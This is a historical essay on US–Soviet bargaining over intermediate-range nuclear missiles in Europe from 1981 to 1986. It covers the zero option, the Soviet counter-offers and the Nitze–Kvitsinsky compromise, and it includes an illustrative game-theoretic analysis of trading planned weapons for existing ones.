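The Soviet Union refused the zero option and made counter-offers. In the summer of 1981, Brezhnev had told Brandt's party that he was ready for a freeze during negotiations, according to a record published by the Wilson Center (1981), and he repeated the offer in Bonn. He said that if NATO accepted, the Soviet Union would also withdraw some of its missiles in advance as a gesture of goodwill. Time's *Schmidt fails to convince Brezhnev that the U.S. wants serious arms talks* (1981) described his promise of large cuts as a "dusted-off version" of an idea from 1979, when he was trying to prevent NATO's original decision.

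He also claimed to have a truer zero option, under which both sides would give up all nuclear weapons aimed at targets in Europe, including short-range ones. NATO relied on such weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, so there was no chance it would accept. TASS seemed to recognise this in February 1982, when it described an alternative in case the West was "not prepared for such a radical solution". Under this alternative, each side would cut its medium-range weapons in or intended for Europe from about 1,000 to 600 by the end of 1985 and to 300 by the end of 1990.

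The limits were equal, but NATO's 300 would have included the British and French forces, which came to 263 by Brezhnev's figures. That would have left the United States room for 37 weapons of any kind, although he credited it with more than 700 at the time. The Soviet Union could have filled its whole allowance with SS-20s. US officials concluded that the plan would keep virtually all American missiles and aircraft of this class out of Europe. Gellner agreed that it favoured Moscow but saw some promise in reducing by stages to an equal level, and suggested that the United States might answer with an amended version.

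### The freeze of March 1982

On 16 March 1982, as the negotiators in Geneva began a two-month recess, Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would stop deploying medium-range missiles in its European territory and would that year withdraw some of those already there. The freeze would last until the two sides reached an agreement or the United States began "practical preparations" to deploy its own missiles.

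The White House replied the same day that this was "neither unilateral nor a moratorium". It was not unilateral because it depended on NATO abandoning its plans, and it was not a moratorium because Soviet forces could still deploy SS-20s in Asia, where some could hit Western Europe. In May Brezhnev met part of this objection by promising to put no more missiles anywhere within reach of Western Europe. Many observers were unimpressed because they believed the Soviet Union had always planned to build about 300 SS-20s, the number it now had.

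The two governments also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was keeping its word. Burt said on 30 June that the Soviet Union had started no new SS-20 bases since the March announcement but had kept building those already begun, completing two in the western part of the country. TASS accused him of knowingly lying.

NATO's main objection to the freeze was that it was lopsided, because even if Moscow observed it perfectly, only the Soviet Union would have had any missiles left. The freeze would have preserved 300 SS-20s and 300 older missiles, apart from the few that Brezhnev meant to withdraw, and kept the American total at zero. Both the zero option and the freeze required NATO to do without its 572 planned missiles. In return, the zero option would have required the Soviet Union to give up about 600 missiles, while the freeze would have required it to give up only some old missiles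 and any further SS-20s it had intended to deploy. Moscow called the zero option lopsided because only the Soviet Union would have had to destroy any missiles.

Brezhnev defended the freeze in Bonn by saying that it was meant to last only while the negotiators worked and would not perpetuate existing levels. He could also argue that it was fair, since the two sides were already equal by his count. By the American count, a freeze would have protected a large Soviet lead. Each government's view of the freeze therefore also depended on which weapons it included.

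Calling the freeze temporary did not reassure NATO, because it would end only with an agreement that Moscow could decline to sign. The freeze would also have removed the pressure on Moscow to sign. When Gromyko complained to Haig in June that the United States had refused to discuss the freeze, Haig was more conciliatory than the White House had been. He did not address the freeze, but he said the Soviets had shown some good faith in a recent proposal in Geneva, especially by accepting that SS-20s east of the Urals could hit European targets.

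### Andropov's offer to match Britain and France

Andropov made a more substantial offer on 21 December 1982, in a speech for the sixtieth anniversary of the Soviet Union. If NATO deployed no new missiles, the Soviet Union would keep only as many missiles in Europe as Britain and France had, "and not a single one more". It would reduce its force by hundreds of missiles, including tens of SS-20s, and make further cuts if Britain and France did. He also wanted equal numbers of medium-range aircraft on each side. Andropov called this an honest zero option between the superpowers, reasoning that the remaining Soviet missiles would balance those of Britain and France.

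By Brezhnev's figures, Britain had 64 missiles and France 98, which would have allowed the Soviet Union 162 in Europe, about a third of the 496 it acknowledged. Unlike the freeze, this would have required large Soviet reductions. But the two sides would have been equal only in missiles. An all-SS-20 force of 162 would have carried 486 warheads, while the British and French missiles carried about 290, counting three per British missile and one per French missile. Moscow could reply that the new British and French missiles would soon reverse that advantage, since Brezhnev expected them to carry six and seven warheads each.

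Britain and the United States rejected the offer at once. Lord Belstead, a Foreign Office minister, called it "bogus" in the House of Lords because it equated Soviet missiles aimed at every country in Western Europe with the strategic forces of Britain and France (Hansard, 1982). Francis Pym, the foreign secretary, told the Commons that the talks were about parity between the United States and the Soviet Union (Hansard, 1982). Neither answer refuted the Soviet point that British missiles could destroy Soviet cities whatever category they belonged to. But Andropov's terms would have left the Soviet Union with a large intermediate-range force in Europe and the United States with none. *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov*, a recent Russian journal article, concludes that Moscow intended to preserve its existing advantage.

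The main proposals would have had the following effects on the two countries' intermediate-range missiles.

| | Soviet missiles | American missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan's zero option | none | none |
| Soviet phased cuts, by 1990 | up to 300 in or intended for Europe | very few, if any |
| Brezhnev's freeze | about 600, less some older ones | none |
| Andropov's offer | about 162 in Europe, plus those in Asia | none |
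| No agreement | about 600 in early 1982 | 572 by 1988 |

By the end of 1982 Moscow had made considerable concessions on the number of its own missiles, but not on the number of American ones. In March 1983 Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, told the Italian newspaper La Repubblica that the Soviet Union would have to take countermeasures even if the United States deployed only 30 or 40 Pershing IIs instead of 108.

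## How the planned missiles became deployed ones, 1982 to 1984

The Geneva talks opened on 30 November 1981 and achieved almost nothing in their first eight months, because Moscow would not accept any new American missiles and Washington would not accept any SS-20s.

Nitze thought delay favoured Moscow. According to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, he feared that Congress might stop paying for the missiles and that allied governments might lose the will to host them. By the summer of 1982 he had decided to look for a deal himself.

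### The walk in the woods

Nitze's instructions let him explore any chance of significant movement with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, and he interpreted them broadly. On 16 July 1982 (the date given by Time), the two men walked in the hills near Geneva. Nitze had brought four papers that nobody in Washington had approved. Sitting on a pile of felled trees, he showed Kvitsinsky a package of 15 points.

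The package would have allowed each side 75 missile launchers in Europe. The United States would have given up the Pershing II and deployed only cruise missiles. Each cruise missile launcher carried four missiles and each SS-20 carried three warheads, so equal launchers meant 300 American warheads and 225 Soviet ones. Moscow would also have frozen its SS-20s in Asia at 90. Graham, who served on Nitze's delegation, told ADST that British and French weapons would not have counted.

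| | Zero option | Nitze–Kvitsinsky compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Europe | none | 75 SS-20s with 225 warheads |
| Soviet missiles in Asia | none | 90 SS-20s with 270 warheads |
| American missiles in Europe | none | 300 cruise missiles with 300 warheads |
| American missiles cancelled | all 572 | 108 Pershing IIs and 164 cruise missiles |

In early 1983 the Soviet Union had 243 SS-20s and 250 older missiles facing Europe, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategy To Derail US INF Deployment* (1983). To get down to the compromise's limit of 75 SS-20s, it would have had to give up 168 of them and all the older missiles, a total of 754 warheads, while the United States would have cancelled 272 planned ones. Judged only by what each side gave up, the compromise was more lopsided than the zero option, because it traded nearly three existing Soviet warheads for each planned American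 one instead of two.

The compromise looks better for Moscow if one compares the weapons each side would have had left. The Soviet Union would have kept 165 SS-20s and faced no Pershing IIs, the missiles it feared most. In return it would have accepted 300 American cruise missiles, whereas the zero option allowed none. NATO would have had some American missiles in Europe to link the continent's defence to the American arsenal, which the zero option could not provide.

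### Why both capitals refused

At first the plan had support in Washington. Graham recalled that the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured it and that Reagan was inclined to like it. Perle was out of town, but when he heard about the plan, he got Weinberger to ask for another meeting and argue against it. At a separate meeting of officials, Perle told Nitze that his trouble was being "an inveterate problem solver".

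Reagan set out his decision on 15 September in a White House directive, *Private INF Exchange* (1982). He would not let the Soviet Union keep a fast ballistic missile while the United States gave up its own and kept only slow cruise missiles. He told his negotiators to continue pressing for zero but to keep the private channel open.

Swiers told Nitze that the State Department would not support the plan. He shared the Pentagon's view that a complete ban would be easier to verify. He also remembered that Carter had persuaded Schmidt to support the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, and then changed his own mind. The allies had now committed themselves to the zero option, and Swiers did not want to abandon them again.

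Nitze thought it was worth giving up the Pershing II to get a deal. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* pointed out that the missile could not reach Moscow and that other American missiles already covered the targets it could hit. This was a fair reply to anyone who wanted the Pershing II for its targets, but it did not address Reagan's objection about speed, which was much the same as Gromyko's earlier complaint about the missile.

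Moscow refused too. Edward Rowny, who led the American delegation to the separate talks on intercontinental weapons, says in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that Moscow refused before Washington did. If so, the White House apparently did not know, because Reagan's directive included instructions for his negotiators on what to say if the Soviets replied. *Time* guessed that Soviet leaders thought they could do better by holding out for no American missiles at all.

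### What Moscow could gain by waiting

Holding out was a reasonable gamble for Moscow in 1982. The compromise would have guaranteed that 300 American missiles would arrive. If West European voters stopped the deployment, none would arrive and Moscow could keep every SS-20. The host governments all faced elections before the missiles were due, and The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes Moscow as betting that the elections would break NATO's unity. Informed Westerners also doubted that the deployment would happen, and early in 1983 Time wrote that the American missiles "may be undeployable".

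The CIA reported in February 1983 that Soviet officials in Geneva had privately acknowledged that they expected NATO to go ahead with deployment. Its analysts inferred that Moscow must have considered an agreement that allowed some cruise missiles but no Pershing IIs, much like the compromise of the previous summer. The inference was sensible, but Moscow never made such an offer.

Soviet leaders may have thought even a modest chance of stopping the deployment was worth waiting for. NATO planned to install the missiles over about five years, so Moscow could still bargain after the first ones arrived. Soviet leaders may also have been unable to change course. Brezhnev died in November 1982, and Andropov disappeared from public view in August 1983. The CIA's *INF Deployment* (1993), a later study of the agency's own work, concluded that Soviet foreign policy had been even more paralysed in these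 years than Washington had realised. It criticised Moscow for making its concessions too late and for rejecting the compromise, which would have caused the United States more trouble with its allies than any other proposal.

### Kohl's election and the interim offer

Schmidt lost office in October 1982, and his conservative successor, Helmut Kohl, faced an election on 6 March 1983. Soviet diplomats concentrated on West Germany in the months before the vote. Gromyko visited Bonn and presented Moscow as the more flexible side, while Soviet officials warned that Moscow would answer NATO's missiles with new ones of its own. In January the New York Times published details of the walk in the woods, which made it harder for Washington to argue that it had explored every compromise.

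American officials told Time that they could not retreat from the zero option before the election because Kohl had supported it publicly and a change would embarrass him. One of Kohl's closest aides called this reasoning nonsense and said the chancellor would be delighted by more flexibility.

Kohl won comfortably. According to the CIA's later study, he soon advised the White House to keep zero as the ultimate goal and propose equal numbers above zero in the meantime. The State and Defense Departments each drew up a version, and Reagan chose a compromise between them. On 30 March he offered to cut the planned American deployment substantially if the Soviet Union reduced its warheads on intermediate-range missiles to an equal level, counted worldwide.

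This was close to what Haig and Burt had wanted to propose in 1981. It followed Nitze's approach only in accepting a number above zero, though his biographer, James Graham Wilson, sees it as that approach becoming official policy. If the two governments had settled on 300 warheads each, the Soviet Union could have kept 100 SS-20s worldwide, compared with 165 under the compromise, and some of the American missiles could have been Pershing IIs. Moscow would have given up more than Nitze had asked and received less in return.

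The interim offer partly answered the complaint about trading existing missiles for planned ones, because the Soviet Union would no longer have had to scrap its whole force. But it would still have had to make nearly all the physical reductions, and British and French forces would still not have counted. In September Reagan told the United Nations that he might not deploy enough missiles in Europe to match the worldwide Soviet total, and that he could accept fewer Pershing IIs. But Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reported that the Soviets never agreed to accept even one new American missile in Western Europe.

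### Protests and parliamentary votes

Protests peaked in autumn 1983. Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues write that more than a million people demonstrated across West Germany. Crowds gathered in Bonn on 22 October, and others formed a human chain about 108 km long between Ulm and Stuttgart. Protesters also blockaded missile depots.

Moscow tried to use this movement but had not created it. The CIA's 1983 assessment describes forged documents, Soviet advice on propaganda and money for Communist parties. Its analysts believed this support had helped the movement grow, but they also found that every host country except Italy had a strong antinuclear movement that did not depend on Soviet involvement. Some of these groups were becoming harder for Moscow to work with. The Dutch Interchurch Peace Council had begun to call more strongly for disarmament by both sides, and the West German Greens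 had broken with the Communists over the same issue.

The demonstrations could stop the missiles only by changing the minds of governments or parliaments, and Kohl's victory had made this much less likely in West Germany, the most important country. He had a 58-seat majority and did not have to face the voters again until 1987. Thatcher won re-election in Britain in June. By early November American intelligence agencies regarded deployment as "all but certain", according to the CIA's later study.

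The protests still had a large effect on West German politics. The Social Democrats, whose own chancellor had pressed for the missiles, reversed their position the weekend before the parliamentary vote and called for a delay. Time described this as the end of a three-decade consensus on defence. On 22 November, after 51 speakers had argued for more than 27 hours, the Bundestag voted 286 to 226 to accept the missiles. The British and Italian parliaments also approved deployment that autumn.

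In 1984 the Dutch government, still doubtful about accepting missiles, put off its decision until November 1985. Moscow could therefore still hope to stop the 48 cruise missiles planned for the Netherlands, though it could no longer expect protest to stop the Pershing IIs.

### The last Soviet offers

Moscow improved its terms as the vote approached. On 26 October Andropov offered to reduce the SS-20s facing Western Europe from 243 to about 140 and to stop adding to the 117 in Asia if NATO cancelled its deployment. He also threatened to leave the talks if the missiles arrived on schedule.

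Over dinner that evening at Nitze's apartment in Geneva, Kvitsinsky suggested another formula. If the United States proposed "equal reductions", each side would subtract 572 warheads. Time reported his calculation that this would leave the Soviet Union with 120 SS-20s. The United States would deploy none of its planned missiles. A few days later Nitze asked whether each side could subtract 472 instead, so that NATO could deploy 100 missiles. Kvitsinsky answered, "It is 572 or nothing."

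Kvitsinsky returned to the idea on 13 November at a hastily arranged meeting in Geneva's botanic garden. He said he had instructions to promise that Moscow would accept equal reductions if Washington proposed them, and would set aside the question of British and French forces for now. Nitze doubted that Washington would turn a Soviet idea into an American proposal, and his government told him to reject the offer.

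Later events make it hard to know how serious the offer was. On 17 November Soviet ambassadors told five West European governments that Nitze had proposed the trade himself, and their letters left out the Soviet concession on Britain and France. Nitze had expected this and had already got Washington to warn the allies. He confronted Kvitsinsky, who insisted the idea had been American and left saying everything was finished. Time magazine could not determine whether Kvitsinsky had tried to save the talks or had set a trap just before the Bundestag vote.

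Brezhnev had called it unfair to exchange existing missiles for planned ones. Two years later, his successors were circulating a formula that traded 572 existing Soviet warheads for 572 American ones, most of which were still in the United States or not yet built. Even if the formula was a trap, it shows that they had come to treat a planned warhead as worth an existing one, at least in this offer. They still wanted to keep 120 missiles while NATO had none.

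### The first missiles and the walkout

The first cruise missiles reached Britain in mid-November. The Soviet delegation could have walked out then, but it scheduled another session for 23 November, the day after the Bundestag vote, to keep pressure on West Germany. The vote went against the Soviets, and at the session Kvitsinsky read a closing statement and said he could not agree to a date for another round. The meeting lasted 25 minutes, according to Time. Within a day of the vote, American transport aircraft had delivered nine Pershing IIs to West Germany.

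By the end of 1983 the United States had sent 41 missiles to Europe, nine Pershing IIs and 32 cruise missiles. The Soviet Union had about 360 SS-20s with 1,080 warheads. A year later the American total was about 100, slightly more than half of them Pershing IIs. The American force was still much smaller than the Soviet one, but by taking the first missiles, the host governments had shown that they could accept the rest.

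Andropov announced countermeasures on 24 November. The Soviet Union would end its freeze on SS-20s in its European territory, speed up preparations to put shorter-range missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and station more nuclear weapons at sea within reach of the United States. American officials told Time that the freeze had been largely a fiction and that Soviet submarines already patrolled off the American coast. The shorter-range missiles in Eastern Europe were a more serious threat to NATO, though Soviet forces could already hit the same countries with SS-20s.

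Moscow did not resume the talks on intercontinental weapons either, and it refused to set a date for the Vienna talks on conventional forces. For the first time in 14 years the superpowers had no arms control negotiations, as Time's *Men of the Year* noted. Some American officials expected the Soviets to return within months, but the missile talks did not resume until March 1985.

In January 1984 Nitze and Reagan agreed that a new offer would reward Moscow for walking out. In March Nitze suggested that the United States might later offer to stop at the 236 missiles it expected to have in Europe at the end of 1985, if the Soviet Union came down to 236 warheads there and made some cuts in Asia. That would have allowed Moscow 78 SS-20s in Europe, almost the number he had discussed with Kvitsinsky in 1982. But if deployment kept to its timetable, the American missiles would now include all 108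 Pershing IIs.

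## What an unbuilt weapon is worth in a bargain

In 1981 an American memorandum called the missiles NATO planned to deploy "paper airplanes." By the end of 1984 about 100 of them were in Western Europe. NATO's planned total was still 572, but Moscow now had much better reason to believe the missiles would arrive, so it had more reason to make concessions to stop them.

A rival gains by giving up something real for something planned if the harm it avoids is worth more to it than the weapons it scraps. The following condition is an illustration, with invented numbers. The rival accepts when

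**p × (1 − r) × H > λ × D**

- p is the chance that the new weapon will be deployed if there is no deal.
- r is the chance that the proposer later revives the programme it has cancelled.
- H is the harm that deployment would do the rival.
- D is the value to the rival of the weapons it must scrap.
- λ (lambda) is the extra weight that people give to losses. At λ = 1 they weigh losses and gains equally.

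Without a deal, the rival keeps its weapons and faces an expected harm of p × H. With a deal, the rival faces that harm only if the proposer revives the programme, so the expected harm falls to p × r × H. The difference is the left-hand side of the condition.

Suppose H is 100, r is 0.1, D is 60 and λ is 1. If the chance of deployment is 0.4, the offer is worth 36 to the rival, which refuses because it would have to give up 60. If deployment is certain, the same offer is worth 90 and the rival accepts. The rival's decision changes at a chance of two in three.

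| | p | D | λ | Harm avoided | Cost as the rival feels it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment in doubt | 0.4 | 60 | 1 | 36 | 60 | refuse |
| Deployment certain | 1 | 60 | 1 | 90 | 60 | accept |
| Deployment in doubt, smaller demand | 0.4 | 30 | 1 | 36 | 30 | accept |
| Deployment certain, losses count double | 1 | 60 | 2 | 90 | 120 | refuse |

In the third case, the proposer gets a deal despite the doubt about its planned weapons by asking for half as much. This works only if the proposer still cancels its whole programme. The Nitze–Kvitsinsky compromise asked less of Moscow than the zero option did, but it also allowed the United States to deploy some missiles, so both sides would have given up less.

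A rival may accept an unfair offer. At p = 1, the deal leaves the rival better off than facing the missiles would, but worse off than if nobody had planned them. Similarly, a person may hand a mugger their wallet to avoid something worse. The condition can explain why a government might accept terms it had called lopsided, but it doesn't show whether the terms were lopsided.

It also assumes that the rival must answer now. Suppose p is 0.7. If the rival accepts now, it gives up weapons worth 60 for an expected benefit of 63, a gain of 3. But if the offer stays open until the parliaments have voted, the rival can wait. There is a 70 percent chance that it will learn the missiles are coming and accept, for a gain of 30. Otherwise it keeps its weapons and faces no new missiles. Waiting is therefore worth 21 on average. Reagan set no deadline in 1981 and softened his terms in March 1983, so Soviet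 leaders had good reason to wait for the votes. By waiting, they risked the United States asking for more once its missiles were in place.

### Bargaining chips

If a rival will make concessions to stop a weapon, a government has a reason to start one. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this logic in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Two states are in dispute, and one of them can invest in new arms. If it succeeds, the other must offer it better terms to avoid a conflict. Instead, they can agree that the first state will not arm and the second will reward it in return. Both can come out ahead because they avoid spending on an arms race or fighting a war.

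In this model, a state gets the reward only because it could have armed. Suppose a weapon costs 20 to develop and would be worth only 10 in service. Developing it is still a good investment if the rival will scrap something in exchange whose removal is worth 60 to the proposer. But the rival can do the same, and both may end up paying for programmes that neither wanted.

Brezhnev's freeze of March 1982 was partly an offer to give up planned missiles. If he already had all the SS-20s he wanted, as many observers believed, there was almost no chance he would add more, so his promise not to was worth almost nothing. Western governments discounted his planned missiles much as he discounted theirs.

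The rival has to estimate p, and the proposer has an incentive to exaggerate it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why talking does not solve this. In his model, one state makes a demand and the other, which alone knows how much it would suffer in a war, accepts or fights. Letting the second state make a statement first does not change the demand or the risk of war, because a state that dreaded war would say the same things as one that did not mind it. Fearon's example is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

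An American statement that the missiles were coming should not have moved Soviet leaders much, because a government that was bluffing would have said the same thing. Paying to produce the missiles and preparing bases for them were better evidence, since a bluffing government would have had little reason to do either. The parliamentary votes of 1983 were better evidence still, because the largest doubt had been whether Western Europe would consent.

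Such actions also make people attached to the programme. The clearest example is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme for defences against nuclear missiles. In October 1985 Moscow offered to cut strategic nuclear forces by half if the United States halted SDI, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*. That was an extraordinary offer for something nobody had built. But *The Strategic Concept*, a later chapter of Wilson's biography of Nitze, describes White House staff and Weinberger's subordinates, including Perle, who did not regard SDI as a bargaining chip and distrusted Nitze because they thought he wanted to trade it away.

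If a government admits that it would readily give up a planned weapon, its rival may conclude that the weapon will never arrive, but a government that truly wants the weapon may turn down a good trade. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, remark that part of negotiating well is persuading an opponent that one would hate to lose what is only a bargaining chip. The American missiles were somewhere between a bargaining chip and a weapon that was truly wanted, since Reagan was willing to cancel them but Quinlan, for one, thought NATO needed them.

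### Shifting power and the harm a weapon does

Fearon's work on shifting power suggests that H should include more than the damage the missiles would do in a war, multiplied by the small chance of one. He considers a state that is about to become stronger and cannot commit to not demanding more once it is. Its rival may attack early because it fears "the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not fear a later attack.

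In his model, the rising state's chance of winning a war goes from w₁ to w₂ after one period. Each later period counts for a fraction δ of the one before, and a war would cost the declining state c, in units where the whole prize is worth 1 per period. Attacking early pays when

**δw₂ − w₁ > c(1 − δ)²**

Suppose the rising state's chance of victory will grow from 0.5 to 0.7, δ is 0.9 and c is 2. The left-hand side is 0.13 and the right-hand side 0.02, so the declining state attacks. If the rising state limits its own growth so that its chance reaches only 0.55, the left-hand side falls just below zero and the declining state no longer gains by attacking. A state may therefore gain by cancelling a weapon even if its rival gives nothing in return. Chadefaux (2011) starts from the same possibility in *Bargaining over power* and notes that states sometimes abandon armament programmes to avoid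 preventive wars.

Washington had no such reason to cancel its missiles for nothing. A nuclear war would have harmed either side far more than any gain in Europe could justify, and there was no sign that Moscow meant to start one over 572 missiles. The part of the argument that applies to the missiles is that a new weapon can weaken a rival's position in every later negotiation, even if nobody fires it. West European governments had feared the SS-20 for this reason, expecting Soviet pressure more than invasion.

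The same argument raises D. If the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles, it would enter the next negotiation weaker, and the United States could not credibly promise not to use that advantage. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and the two countries went to war. One of the main reasons for the refusal was that Finnish leaders did not trust Stalin to stop at the islands.

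The two sides can get around the problem if they can trade in small pieces. Fearon observes that the problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would change the balance sharply, and he works through the mathematics in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). Missiles are easier to divide than a fortress or a strait. Two states with missiles can scrap them in matching batches, and each can stop if the other does. A state with only plans can lower its planned total at each step, but its rival will see no missiles destroyed.

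### Whether a cancelled programme stays cancelled

Fearon's commitment problem also determines r. Moscow had to consider whether a later president would revive the missiles, and Washington had to consider whether the Soviet army would hide some of its missiles. Coe and Vaynman ask why governments do not solve such problems with inspections, since inspectors with unlimited access could detect nearly any violation and would cost much less than an arms race.

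They answer that inspectors also see things they did not come to see. An agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side learns how to defeat its host. Sometimes no level of access meets both needs. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, inspectors looking for banned weapons had to visit the office responsible for hiding them. That office also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

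Coe and Vaynman apply this to the missile talks of the early 1980s. The United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, which Moscow saw as a way to study its weapons. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections at their own factories either. The dispute over inspections was a real obstacle, but it probably did not decide the outcome in 1983. Moscow was then refusing to accept even one new American missile, and better inspection rules would not have changed that.

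They also argue that a limit of zero needs closer monitoring than a limit of, say, 100 weapons, because a few hidden weapons matter more against a state that has none. The Pentagon had thought a ban would be the easiest limit to verify. A ban does make violations easier to recognise, but it may also make them more valuable. For intermediate-range missiles, that added value was probably small, because each superpower would have kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

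Reviving the American deployment would have been unusually hard to hide. The United States might have resumed production quietly, but the missiles needed bases in Western Europe, where parliaments would debate them and newspapers would report the construction. An r of 0.1 may therefore be a reasonable guess for this case, though it would be much too low for a programme that a government could restart in secret at home. With r at 0.5, the offer in the example would be worth only 50 even if deployment were certain, and the rival would refuse to give up weapons worth 60.

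### Why losses count for more

The case for setting λ above 1 comes from psychology. In a standard experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, researchers gave coffee mugs to half of a class and asked each owner for a selling price. They asked the other students how much money would be as good as getting a mug. Both groups could go home with either a mug or cash, but the owners valued the mug at $7.12 and the others at $3.50, so having the mug for a few minutes roughly doubled its value.

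Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who first proposed in prospect theory that losses weigh more than gains, had earlier applied the idea to disarmament. If two countries each cut their arsenals by 10 per cent, each feels its own cut more than it enjoys the other's. Kahneman and Renshon call the result "concession aversion". Renshon told Harvard Magazine that a loss has about 2.5 times the impact of an equal gain, so a cut of 100 missiles on each side will seem unfair to both. Each would want the other to scrap 250 in return for its own 100.

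Trading deployed weapons for planned ones makes this worse for the rival, because only the rival gives up something it already has. With λ at 2, the loss from scrapping the Soviet weapons in the example rises from 60 to 120, and Moscow refuses even if the American missiles are certain to arrive (p = 1). The proposer could still get a deal in that case by asking for weapons worth less than 45.

But much depends on what the rival regards as normal. If Soviet leaders took a Europe without Pershing IIs for granted, their arrival would also have felt like a loss, and λ would apply to both sides of the condition and cancel out. Moscow would still have had a reason to hold out, because the zero option meant accepting a certain loss to avoid a possible one. People dislike a certain loss more than a probable one with the same average. Kahneman and Renshon report that a large majority would rather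 take a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for certain.

The two governments also started from different ideas of normal. According to Kahneman and Renshon, people get used to gains almost at once but adjust to losses slowly. In their example, a country that captures territory soon regards it as its own while the loser still thinks of it as stolen, so both believe they are defending what is theirs. Something similar may have happened with the SS-20. Moscow counted the missile as part of an existing balance, while NATO saw it as a recent disturbance of that balance. *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining* (Maresca, 2025) builds such conflicting starting points into a formal model, where they can make conflict unavoidable even if neither side has secrets and both can keep their promises.

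The experiments Kahneman and Renshon rely on did not involve conflict, and the two researchers warn that nobody can use the results to predict what a national leader will do. Experienced traders show little loss aversion, and the effect disappears for goods that people hold only to exchange. A Soviet general might have felt the loss of an SS-20 keenly but hardly minded losing a 20-year-old SS-4 that he was already replacing. Applying a λ of 2 or 2.5 to governments and their missiles is therefore a guess.

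### Who makes the offer

A proposal can also lose value because of who makes it, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. The best-known experiment on it concerns Soviet and American nuclear weapons. In *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, Ross (1995) reports a street survey that he, Stillinger and colleagues carried out in the United States in 1986. They showed passers-by a plan for both superpowers to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and keep cutting over about 15 years until very few remained. The wording was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some people the plan was Reagan's, others that it was Gorbachev's, and the rest that it came from a group of neutral analysts.

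Ninety per cent of those who thought the plan was Reagan's reacted favourably, compared with 80 per cent of those who thought it was the analysts' and 44 per cent of those who thought it was Gorbachev's. Compared with attributing the plan to the analysts, attributing it to Reagan therefore raised support only a little, while attributing it to Gorbachev cut support by nearly half.

The survey respondents were pedestrians giving quick opinions, with no advisers and nothing at stake. Some of their suspicion was also sensible. A rival is unlikely to propose a plan that harms its own interests, and people who cannot judge the details of an arms plan may reasonably judge it partly by who proposed it.

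A later experiment by Maoz, Ward and colleagues, which Kahneman and Renshon summarise, used a real peace plan written by the Israeli government. Israeli Jews rated it lower when the researchers said it came from the Palestinians. Hawkish Israeli Jews also thought a plan was bad for Israel when they believed it came from Israel's dovish government of the time. So people can mark a proposal down even when its author is not a foreign enemy.

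In the acceptance condition, this kind of suspicion would lower the rival's estimate of p or H, or raise its estimate of r. If Moscow discounted an offer by a third because it was American, an offer worth 90 would fall to 60 and no longer exceed the value of what Moscow would give up. But a Soviet analyst would have been partly right to think that Washington was offering to cancel the missiles because it doubted they would ever be deployed, since Perle himself had such doubts.

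The negotiators in Geneva cared about who made a proposal too. Kvitsinsky, for example, wanted equal reductions to come as an American proposal. If the American public resembled the passers-by of 1986, that would have made the formula more popular in the United States.

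## Moscow accepts zero, 1985 to 1987

The superpowers resumed arms talks in Geneva in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. The talks now covered three subjects: intercontinental weapons, intermediate-range missiles, and space weapons and missile defence. Either government could hold up an agreement on one subject until it got its way on another, and Moscow changed its mind more than once about whether to do this. Reagan later said that he and Gorbachev agreed at their first meeting, that November, to seek a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles (Reagan Library, 1987).

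### The plan of January 1986

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of 1999. An American interagency paper, the Arms Control Support Group's *Responding to Gorbachev's January Proposals* (1986), sets out his three stages. In the first, lasting five to eight years, the two superpowers would halve the weapons that could reach each other's territory, give up space weapons and eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Britain and France would not build up their forces. In the second, starting in 1990, the other nuclear powers would join in. In the third, starting in 1995, all of them would scrap their remaining nuclear weapons.

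For Europe, this was close to Reagan's zero option, but with conditions he had never accepted. The American paper described much of it as repackaged old Soviet positions. It also warned that a timetable for abolition could stop Western programmes long before any weapons were abolished. It questioned why Britain should pay for new Trident missiles if it would have to give them up in about eight years.

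Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, had a few officers draft the plan in secret in 1985, according to Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton's chapter in Gassert, Geiger and Wentker's *The INF Treaty of 1987* (2021). Like some of the Pentagon officials behind the 1981 offer, the drafters reportedly thought the other side would almost certainly refuse and their own would gain a propaganda advantage. Gorbachev and Reagan both took the plan more seriously than the drafters did. Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". His formal reply in February dealt only with intermediate-range missiles.

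By the autumn the two governments were discussing an interim limit of 100 warheads each in Europe. Moscow had refused in 1983 to accept even one new American missile there, but was now prepared to let the United States keep 100 warheads.

### Reykjavik and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev proposed eliminating the missiles in Europe and negotiating later about those in Asia, while Reagan wanted to settle on the interim limit. Gorbachev remarked that the Americans did not seem to like their own zero option. According to the Office of the Historian's record, Reagan replied that he liked it a lot, but only if it applied worldwide, because the Soviet army could easily move SS-20s from Asia to within range of Europe.

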